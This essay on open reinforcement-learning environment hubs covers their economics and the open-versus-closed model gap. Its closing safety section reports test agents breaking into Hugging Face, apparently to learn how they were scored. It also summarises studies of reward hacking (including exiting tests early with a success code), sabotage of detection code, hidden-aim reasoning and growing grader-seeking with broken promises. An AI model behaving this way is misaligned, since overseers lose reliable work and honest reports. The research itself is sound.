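Many training frameworks keep their environments in subfolders of the training code, so an outsider has to learn the whole codebase to change one task. If each environment is a separate package, the training program needs only its name, and the same package also works for evaluation.

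One of the simpler packages is alphabet-sort, which asks a model to sort people's names and sometimes sends more names in later turns. The package draws the names at random, so it can produce new tasks indefinitely. Its grader measures how similar the model's list is to the correct one, from 0 to 1, and raises the result to the fourth power, so a list with a similarity of 0.8 earns only 0.41. To add an environment like this, a contributor writes the package, tries it on an existing model and uploads it to the hub, where other people can see its code and test results.

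In *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025), an independent developer installed the alphabet-sort environment and tested a model with 600 million parameters on five tasks, with three rollouts of each. The model's average reward was 0.403, and it rose to 0.578 after about eight hours of GRPO training on two rented chips. Scores varied so much that 15 rollouts were too few to rule out luck, but a larger test confirmed the improvement.

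Users can also train models on chips that Prime Intellect manages. The company's *Introducing Lab* (2026) gives a settings file of about ten lines that specifies a model, the alphabet-sort environment, 100 training steps and 16 rollouts per task. One command starts the run, and the company charges by the token.

Brown has shown the same process with a more useful skill, answering questions by searching Wikipedia. According to AI Engineer's *RL Environments at Scale*, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from about 55% to 89%. Brown didn't say whether the test questions were separate from the training questions, so some of that gain could come from memorisation.

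### Who pays for a free hub?

Prime Intellect pays some contributors $100 to $500 for small jobs that anyone can attempt, and $1,000 to $5,000 or more for harder ones that builders have to apply for (*Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program*, 2025). The company committed hundreds of thousands of dollars to these grants and invited other organisations to sponsor more. It also runs a residency that gives researchers computing power and a stipend.

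Many of the bounties are for converting an existing benchmark. For the larger bounties, the builder has to reproduce the benchmark's known scores on several models before getting paid. This is a good check that the copy is faithful, but a faithful copy also includes the original's faulty tests.

These sums are small compared with commercial prices. A budget of $500,000 would pay for 1,000 bounties at $500 each. At the prices AI companies pay, it would buy about 25 clones of simple websites at $20,000 each, but not two clones of Slack.

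Prime Intellect's own business is much larger. Intel Capital, one of its investors, reports in *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* that the company has more than $100 million in annualised revenue and more than 6,000 customers. Customers use its platform to compare and rent computing power from many providers and pay for what they use, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*. A free environment can therefore bring in money whenever someone rents chips to train in it, which gives the company a lasting reason to maintain the hub. The company has less reason to check every environment, because customers pay the same for a training run whether the grader is sound or faulty.

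The investors also include Brendan Foody of Mercor and Nic Ouporov of Fleet, whose companies sell environments. Vendors evidently don't see open hubs only as a threat, perhaps because much of what a hub shares is not what they sell.

### Four things that can be open

An "open" environment project can release any of four things: the interface, the system that runs the sandboxes, the tasks (with any software the agent uses) and the graders. The interface is the set of commands that training code uses to start a task, send an action and receive the result.

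The interface and sandbox system are infrastructure, and only the tasks and graders determine what a model learns. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* calls the grader the most important part.

OpenEnv is mainly an interface. Training code calls `reset()` to start an episode, `step()` to send an action and `state()` to check on the episode. The design follows Gymnasium, a standard library from older reinforcement learning. Each environment runs in a container that the training code reaches over the web, so the two can run on different machines. OpenEnv is experimental and comes with a warning to expect bugs and changes.

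OpenEnv's governing committee includes Meta's PyTorch team, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and Prime Intellect, as well as the environment vendors Mercor and Fleet AI. Surge, Scale AI, Turing and Halluminate are among its listed supporters. A common interface lets vendors sell one product to several customers without rebuilding it for each. They don't have to give anything away, since OpenEnv's command for publishing an environment has a "private" option. The project's examples are mostly simple, such as Wordle, Sudoku and an environment that repeats whatever the agent sends.

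NVIDIA has released more of the tasks themselves. It published 17 new environments with its Nemotron 3 Super model and more than 70 with Nemotron 3 Ultra, along with the datasets it used in training, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The environments cover subjects such as programming, formal proofs, finance and resistance to jailbreaks, and come in a library called NeMo Gym, which can also run environments from OpenEnv and verifiers. NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym* describes separate interfaces for agents, tasks and graders, so a user can test a different agent without changing the grader. As a chipmaker, NVIDIA gains from more training, much as Prime Intellect does.

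Moonshot AI took the opposite approach in July 2026, when it released AgentENV, the sandbox system behind Kimi K3. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports that the system starts a small virtual machine in under 50 milliseconds and can copy a running one up to 16 times. Copying could help avoid rewarding every command in a successful rollout. If an agent has just found the faulty function in a program, 16 copies can each try a different repair from that point, so any difference in their scores comes from the repairs. But AgentENV contains no tasks or graders, so it isn't enough to repeat Kimi K3's training.

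| Project | Interface | Sandbox system | Tasks | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments Hub | Open | Hosted service | Open in published packages | Open in published packages |
| OpenEnv | Open | Standard containers, run by the user or a host | Some open, publisher can keep them private | Some open, publisher can keep them private |
| NeMo Gym | Open | Connects to other systems | Open, including Nemotron training data | Open |
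| AgentENV | Open, compatible with an existing toolkit | Open | None | None |

A fully open package can still depend on a closed service. Prime Intellect's web-research environment, for example, sends queries to the search service Serper and then opens live web pages. Anyone can read its code, but its results change as the web changes, and it stops working if Serper does.

### How many environments are there?

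Prime Intellect's hub had more than 400 environments in October 2025 and more than 1,000 by February 2026, from over 250 creators. Users had downloaded them more than 100,000 times, about 100 times each on average. The download count probably overstates the number of users, because the training program installs an environment automatically when a run needs it. Customers also completed more than 3,000 training runs during the private test of the hosted service, which is a better sign of use, although Prime Intellect doesn't break these down by environment.

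Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* advertises a much larger number in its title, more than 365,000 environments for software engineering, terminal use and web search. Each task counts as an environment, and the tasks are grouped into 23 sets. The 11 software-engineering sets hold 198,581 tasks, and one public collection, SWE-smith, supplies 83,519. Most of the tasks were already public. Prime Intellect mainly made the sets compatible, which saves other developers a lot of work because each set had come with its own harness, grading scripts and ways of failing.

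Nobody has published how many hub environments are more than ports of known benchmarks. Brown describes a mixture of reimplemented papers, adapted benchmarks, games and original tasks. NVIDIA's 70 environments also combine new datasets with popular benchmarks. Adding the projects' totals would count some environments twice, because the libraries can run each other's packages.

Some of the work is original. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* describes AutomationBench, a set of 600 office-automation tasks that the software company Zapier built on the platform. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) introduces a public environment in which one AI agent keeps writing new and harder tasks as part of a two-agent game. The company built it because environments with thousands of tools "remain scarce in the open-source community". That was in May 2026, after the hub had passed 1,000 environments,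 so only particular kinds were scarce.

Quality varies among the environments and tasks that people have checked. By October 2025 Prime Intellect had reviewed just over 80 of its 400 environments. The 365,000 tasks include collections with known faults. Rajan found incorrect patches that had been rewarded in SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, and Yao and colleagues filtered out most of *Tmax*. A shared interface makes such tasks easier to run, but someone still has to repair or remove the bad ones.

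### INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect tested its own hub by training INTELLECT-3 on it. The model has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Senghaas and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and trained it on six groups of tasks.

| Field | Tasks for reinforcement learning | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 29,300 | Public dataset |
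| Mathematics | 21,200 | Four public datasets |
| Logic puzzles | 11,600 | Public dataset |
| Programming | 8,600 | Prime Intellect's earlier public dataset |
| Web research | 2,200 | Z.ai's public dataset |
| Software engineering | Not stated | Public collections of GitHub tasks |

The environments were new packages of mostly existing tasks. Outside web research and software engineering, most of the tasks require an answer rather than a series of actions.

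The rule-based mathematics grader rejected a noticeable share of correct answers, so Senghaas and colleagues had a second model recheck every answer it marked wrong. They also excluded rollouts from training when a sandbox failed.

The natural comparison is with GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai trained from the same base model.

| Benchmark | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.5 (over three times as large) |
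|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 90.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 83.5 |

INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's version on all six, and beat the larger GLM-4.5 on mathematics and programming. These results are good evidence that a company that isn't among the largest developers can run a modern training process with public tools and data.

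It is much weaker evidence about environments. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from millions of examples, many of them written by DeepSeek-R1, so part of the improvement came from distillation. Less than 1% of the tokens in those examples were generated in the hub's environments. Scores generally rose during reinforcement learning too, but Senghaas and colleagues didn't train a second model on fewer environments for comparison. None of the six benchmarks requires a model to act in software, so they can't measure how much the web-research and software-engineering environments helped.

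The run does suggest that Prime Intellect was not short of public environments at the time. It used "only a small slice" of the 500 or more then on the hub, and both rewards and benchmark scores were still rising when training stopped. Senghaas and colleagues expected substantial further gains from training longer in the same environments. The whole project, including supervised training and trial runs, used 512 chips over two months. If the chips ran constantly, that is about 740,000 chip-hours, or $1.5 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. Prime Intellect probably spent more on computing for this model than it had committed to bounties.

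The company later trained the model further on mathematics, coding, software engineering and agent tasks. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1* (2025) releases the resulting model under permissive licences but reports no benchmark scores, so it doesn't show how much the extra agent training helped. Prime Intellect announced no INTELLECT-4 in the first half of 2026, but it joined NVIDIA's coalition for developing Nemotron models, and the two companies built 2,500 office tasks for one of those models.

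### Upkeep and rewards

Environments need maintenance because the software around them changes. A package can pin the versions of the programs it depends on, which keeps old results reproducible, but it may then stop working with newer training code. AI Engineer reports that the new version of the verifiers library splits an environment into tasks, harness and runtime, and replaces the old way of writing rubrics. This should make environments easier to recombine, but contributors have to rewrite their packages to benefit. NVIDIA has also had to repair its first environments to make them work properly in training.

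Bounties pay builders to finish an environment but not to maintain it. A builder who earned $300 for converting a benchmark has little reason to return a year later when a user finds a faulty test. Popular environments can attract volunteers, as popular open-source programs do. But there are about four environments per creator, so many probably depend on one person.

The best builders can also earn more by selling their environments privately. A realistic accounting system with sound graders could sell for far more than a bounty, and exclusive rights would raise the price further. Companies that build environments from their own work may prefer to keep them. The finance company Ramp used Prime Intellect's platform to train a small model that finds answers in spreadsheets 4% more accurately than Claude Opus 4.6. Publishing that environment would help Ramp's competitors train the same skill.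 Public hubs are therefore likely to get more academic benchmarks, games and demonstrations than detailed copies of business software.

Licensing has the same effect. A contributor can release original code under a permissive licence, but can't license Slack's name, artwork or text to others. Slack's lawyers can see a clone that is shared publicly, while a vendor that sells one privately shows it only to a few customers. Code repositories are easier to share because most already have open-source licences, though anyone who redistributes them has to follow each licence's terms.

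### When published tasks leak

Publishing a task also makes it less trustworthy as a test. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Brown describes an evaluation as an environment used for measuring but not for training. Nothing in the package stops a developer from training on it. Prime Intellect's 23 task sets include the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro alongside collections meant for training. A careful developer will keep the two kinds separate, but outsiders usually can't check whether a developer has done so.

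Answers can also spread without anyone training on the package. The evaluation command in *Exploring Environments Hub* has an option that uploads a model's prompts and answers to Hugging Face, and the developer used it to publish two sets of results. If a company later collects those pages for pretraining, its training data may include both the tasks and some correct answers. This does little harm with alphabet-sort, which generates new lists each time. It matters more for a fixed task, such as repairing a particular software bug, because a model that has memorized the fix can pass without finding the fault.

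Leaked tasks can lose their training value too. If a model has memorized the answer and passes all eight rollouts, GRPO gets no training signal from the group. If it recalls the answer in only some rollouts, those rollouts get rewarded and training reinforces recall instead of debugging. Maintainers can reduce the problem by generating fresh tasks or keeping some private, but other people can't inspect the graders of private tasks, which defeats part of the purpose of an open hub.

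## Do closed environments keep rivals behind?

In August 2025, Prime Intellect warned that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and closed. Most of the best environments stayed closed over the following year. Prime Intellect also predicted that open models could lead the field if enough people shared environments and training tools.

### How large is the gap?

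In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points. Later measurements cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by the UK AI Security Institute.

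| Published | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber skills (UK AI Security Institute) | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Understanding furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

The general lag grew by only a month, which weakly supports the warning. The longer lags come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened since. Open-weight models have trailed by roughly three to nine months since mid-2023, according to a talk from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. The gap is therefore older than the boom in environments, and much of it must have other causes.

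The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every seven months, a four-month lead means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as their rivals can. If it doubles every four months, the same lead means they can handle tasks twice as long.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. By that measure, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched GPT-5.4. But Claude Fable 5 already scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2, and the measure doesn't predict how long an open-weight model would take to catch up.

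On agent tasks, the best open-weight model came close to the leading closed models in July 2026. *Kimi K3* gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo rating) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (tool use) | 73.2 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command line) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
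| AutomationBench (office automation) | 30.8 | 29.1 | 29.7 |

On the usual Elo scale, a 92-point difference means judges would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's about 63% of the time. Open-weight models also differ widely from one another. GLM-5.2 scored only 12.9 on AutomationBench and 46.2 on DeepSWE.

Benchmarks probably make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is in daily use. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores. Florian Brand, who works at Prime Intellect, found K3's code simpler and more readable than the code from OpenAI's coding agent, but the agent then caught unusual cases that K3 had missed. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Lambert, Brand rates K3 as about equal to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for this work.

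### Open weights, private environments

Moonshot published K3's weights and its sandbox system, but no tasks or graders. DeepSeek and MiniMax have likewise described how they make environments while keeping most of them private. The narrow gap therefore shows that well-funded companies can rebuild closed environments for themselves, but it doesn't show that public environments are enough.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has helped build the open Olmo models, visited several Chinese AI companies in spring 2026. According to a summary of his *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026), the companies preferred to build their reinforcement-learning data rather than buy it. *The data industry is still immature* attributes this to the poor quality of what vendors sold. Researchers spent much of their time building environments by hand, and ByteDance and Alibaba had internal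 annotation teams to help.

By July, Lambert and Brand were hearing that Chinese developers also wanted to buy environments. Brand suggested that these developers might get the same environments as American companies at a discount by buying them later. Once a vendor's first customer has moved on to harder tasks, the vendor has good reason to sell the old environments cheaply, if the contract allows it. In that case, exclusive contracts would delay rivals but not shut them out.

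Testing whether public environments are enough would require training one copy of a model on public environments alone and another with private ones added, then comparing them in held-out software. Nobody has published such a test, and INTELLECT-3 did not include one. There is some indirect evidence from American open-weight developers, who can use every public hub, but Lambert and Brand put none of them among the five leading open-weight developers in July. A lack of private environments could explain this, but less experience could explain it equally well. People at several of these companies have told Lambert that matching the Chinese models is harder than they expected.

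### How distillation replaces an environment

A company can keep an environment private and still sell access to a model trained in it. Suppose a developer trains a model in a private copy of an accounting program, and the model learns to reconcile the totals before filing a report. A rival can't see the program, the tasks or the grader, but it can give the finished model an accounting job, record every command the model issues, and train a weaker model to imitate them. The rival still needs some software for the stronger model to work in, but it can use far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning requires.

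Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Much of this traffic concerned coding and tool use. The paper also describes two other ways to replace part of an environment. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, and distillers can have a strong model write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

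The amount of data was large enough to matter. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, the supervised training set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens.

GRPO needs rollouts by the student model itself, which distillation can't supply. If the student tends to repeat a failed command, it has to make that mistake in an environment and get a low score before reinforcement learning can correct it. A recording of a teacher that never makes the mistake doesn't show how to recover from it. The student also needs an environment to find strategies that its teacher never used.

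Using a rival's model to grade those attempts is possible but awkward. Lambert recalls that one company's final reinforcement-learning run had 20 to 40 million rollouts. Grading 30 million of them with one request each would take nearly twice as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to all three companies. If each rollout used 100,000 tokens and the price were $5 per million tokens, grading would cost $15 million. A large developer could afford that, but training would have to wait for the replies, and the rival could interrupt the run by blocking the account.

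DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cover only 0.5% of such a run, even if all of them were grading requests. But they would cover 50 rounds of the size Golubev and colleagues used, enough for a serious experiment. A developer could also use a sample of that size to train its own grader and stop paying for the stronger model.

Imitating another developer's model is unreliable. Lambert says researchers have repeatedly found that the strongest model in a field isn't necessarily the best teacher, and that nobody knows exactly why. Lambert guesses that Chinese developers gain a few months in a niche field by starting with samples from American models, then do the same hard work on tasks and graders as everyone else.

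### How much of the catching up is copying?

The US government gives distillation a much larger role. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also accused MiniMax of extracting reinforcement-learning data.

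China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson calls distillation a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. The spokesperson focuses more on defending the practice than on denying that it happened.

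A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents shows that distillation has spread from academic experiments into industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between US and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other factors.

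The documents and the traffic show that Chinese developers distil a great deal, but not how good their models would have been without it. Brand argues that if distillation were enough, everyone could catch up with GLM or K3 by training on their outputs, but K3 had been out for only about a week, which was too soon to tell. K3's scores are better evidence that distillation isn't enough. It beat Fable 5 on several benchmarks, including one of very long coding jobs (42 to 35), and a model that only imitates another seldom surpasses it. Moonshot could have distilled other models too, but K3 probably also gained a lot from Moonshot's own reinforcement learning.

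In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI gives a middle estimate. It tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. If distillation cut the computing power needed to a third, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power would perform as if it had about a third. Epoch AI also expects such developers to need their own environments and reinforcement learning.

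The leading companies could make environments matter more by restricting access to their models. They already hide most of their models' reasoning, and Brand expects them to keep more of their best models from the public. Rivals without a strong model to learn from would have to train their own more by trial and error, which takes more environments.

### Chips and cheaper expertise

A shortage of computing power is the most obvious reason Chinese developers would stay behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Several things reduce this disadvantage. Chinese developers serve fewer paying customers, so they can use more of their chips for research. Lambert thinks their use of restricted chips, either smuggled or located abroad, increased greatly in late 2025 and early 2026. Domestic chips can also generate rollouts, which is much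 of the work in reinforcement learning, even where developers prefer Nvidia's chips for pretraining.

Cheaper skilled labour may also help Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 at American ones. Part of that difference comes from postings that state no experience requirement. Among Chinese postings that state one, the average is 3.4 years.

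This is why some people think environments let countries with many skilled workers compete on more equal terms. Such a country can't quickly make advanced chips, but it can train programmers and accountants to build and check tasks. If a million tasks each need two hours of checking, the checking costs $200 million at $100 an hour and $60 million at an illustrative $30 an hour.

Cheap labour gives only a limited advantage. American companies and their vendors can hire the same people abroad, and some already do. Language models are also taking over much of the work of building environments, which shifts the cost from wages to computing power. Cheap labour helps most with tasks that models do badly, such as finding unfair tests, but for those a developer needs experienced people more than a large number of them. A country with skilled workers and few chips might therefore earn more by selling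 environments than by training models.

### Who gains from open environments?

The largest companies can use every public task that a small laboratory can, and they have more computing power to train on those tasks. Epoch AI makes the general point that if an advance helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold.

But a shared pool helps the company with fewer environments more. Suppose a leading company has 1,000 private environments and a rival has 100. If both add the same 500 public ones, the leader goes from having 10 times as many environments as the rival to 2.5 times as many. Under the formula E^α × C^β, with the earlier illustrative values of α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the leader's performance advantage from environments falls from 26% to about 10%. Sharing environments would not reduce the advantage from computing power, and a tenfold lead there would still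 double the leader's performance relative to the rival's.

A smaller developer also needs fewer environments. Under He and colleagues' recipe, a developer with a tenth of the computing power should use about half as many environments and tasks. A public pool that is too small for OpenAI could therefore be large enough for a start-up. Many public tasks are also too easy to teach a frontier model anything but are still useful for training a small one.

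Academics would probably gain the most from shared environments, relative to what they have now. Few universities could pay commercial prices, and without shared environments they can't repeat or check much of what companies report about agent training. Sharing would improve research more than it would help universities build competitive models, because they would still lack the chips.

For a company that trains models for its own product, the most useful environment is that product, which it has no reason to publish. In Sequoia Capital's interview with Prime Intellect, Johannes Hagemann cites Cursor, which trained its Composer model inside its own programming tool. Such a company benefits more from an open-weight model to start from, free training software, and public environments it can copy as templates. Hagemann also argues that as products like Claude Code grow, their makers have less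 incentive to make their models work well in competing tools. That gives competitors a reason to train their own models.

Even a complete set of public environments would leave out the tasks that companies build from their users' work. Interconnects' *My bets* argues that reinforcement learning has made access to real-world use more important for continued progress.

### Depending on Chinese weights

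Americans who want open models increasingly rely on Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on them, and Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 from a Z.ai base model. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) attributes their appeal to lower prices, freedom to customise and capabilities about 90% of an American model's.

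Lambert said in July that Washington was considering ways to restrict the best Chinese models, perhaps through the threat of legal trouble rather than an explicit ban. Lambert objects that American defenders would lose the models while attackers elsewhere kept them. When an AI agent tried to break into Hugging Face that month, safeguards on GPT and Claude blocked the company from using them to analyse the attack, so it used GLM, a Chinese model.

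Open environments would reduce this dependence only partly, because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, which an environment can't replace. American companies such as NVIDIA and Thinking Machines train their own open-weight models and could use public environments to improve them. Chinese developers could download the same environments, but they already build their own on a large scale, so they would probably gain less than the American start-ups and universities that can't.

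## What would open environments change for safety research?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test would score them. Perhaps training had rewarded them for working out what graders check. To test that explanation, a researcher would need the training tasks and graders, copies of the model saved at several points in training (checkpoints), and a record of which tasks came before each checkpoint. Most outside researchers have none of this material, which OpenAI holds.

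Outsiders have usually tested only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do this work inside AI companies.

When Prime Intellect opened its hub, it complained that open research lacked the tools to study many questions that large developers consider critical. A hub can supply tasks and graders, but not a company's checkpoints or training records, which some of the most important safety results have depended on.

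### When cheating on tests spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the test program early with the exit code that signals success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, which they chose because these tricks worked in them.

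The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the graders had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding its real aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Telling the model during training that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, though it still cheated. So what a model learns from a faulty grader seems to depend partly on whether the model regards the exploit as forbidden.

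The researchers taught the tricks in advance and picked vulnerable environments, so the 12% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary training has this effect. Outsiders can repeat the basic experiment with an open-weight model and public coding tasks that have known loopholes. Only Anthropic can find out how common such loopholes are in its environments and how often its models find them unprompted.

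### Siding with the grader

A model can also learn reward-seeking, a broader habit of acting on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped may do so out of habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards that.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that wants to do the task properly behave identically whenever the grader rewards proper work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on about 9,200 invented memos, news articles and papers. In these documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership,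 prefers the opposite style. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is:

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when the other authority prefers it

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The documents have to describe what both the grader and the users prefer, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and adopt the style to please them. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since models can recognise that as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the style that users preferred.

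As a check, the researchers trained three models to please a known authority, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified that authority each time. They also measured models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, this training raised the gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less for a version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat only weakly.

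The main experiment used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its preferences among the other authorities changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues then studied honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not finish its job without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

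| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied its odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A developer who tested the late checkpoint only when the model expected honesty to be rewarded would have thought it fairly trustworthy.

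These results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which also had safety training. The trend was also stronger in some evaluations than in others. The invented documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both beliefs lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises. But the large change in the gap is hard to explain without some growth in reward-seeking.

If a model mainly wants a grader's approval, its good behaviour may not last when no grader is present. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses a wider group of such motives. It considers AIs with these motives more likely than classic schemers, which pursue hidden long-term goals, and easier to defend against. But it expects them to pose some of the same catastrophic risks early on, and to risk an enormous loss of control if they become far more capable than people.

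### Variety may strengthen the wrong habit

The o3 study shows what happened as training continued, but it can't show which tasks were responsible. One theory blames their variety. A simple model of selection shows why. If a share p of a model's rollouts has some trait, training changes that share roughly in proportion to:

p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

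Adding environments weakens narrow tricks compared with habits that work everywhere. Suppose a trick raises the reward by 0.2 in one environment out of 100 and does nothing in the others. Its average advantage is 0.002. A habit of working out what the grader rewards might raise the reward by 0.2 in all 100, so its average advantage is 0.2. If training used only the environment where the trick works, the two would have equal advantages.

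*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it against several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

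An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis from a toy model. Reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments were varied enough. On a log-log plot of starting probability against variety, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominated and where it didn't was close to a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability could be offset by multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor each time.

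Developers have good reason to want that variety. He and colleagues found that training on new repositories and apps improved performance on unfamiliar ones. *TRON* (2026), a collection of 520 environments for reasoning about images, recommends making training environments as diverse as possible, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities a future task will need. But the same training that teaches a model to search an unfamiliar repository before editing it could also teach it to search for the grader.

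But doing the task honestly also works across environments. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honesty only where graders make mistakes or leave something to guess. Suppose a model can fool the grader on 5% of tasks. An honest model passes half of all tasks, while a reward-seeker passes all of that 5% and half of the rest. The reward-seeker's average reward is 0.525, compared with 0.5 for the honest model. Cutting the share of faulty graders to 1% reduces this advantage from 0.025 to 0.005. If the faults differ between environments, a model can't exploit them all with one fixed trick, but it might by studying each grader. Varied environments with carelessly built graders are therefore probably the worst combination.

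Even perfect graders might not remove reward-seeking once a model has learned it. They would give a reward-seeker and an honest model the same score, so training would not favour the honest one. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that broadening the training tasks alone will solve the problem.

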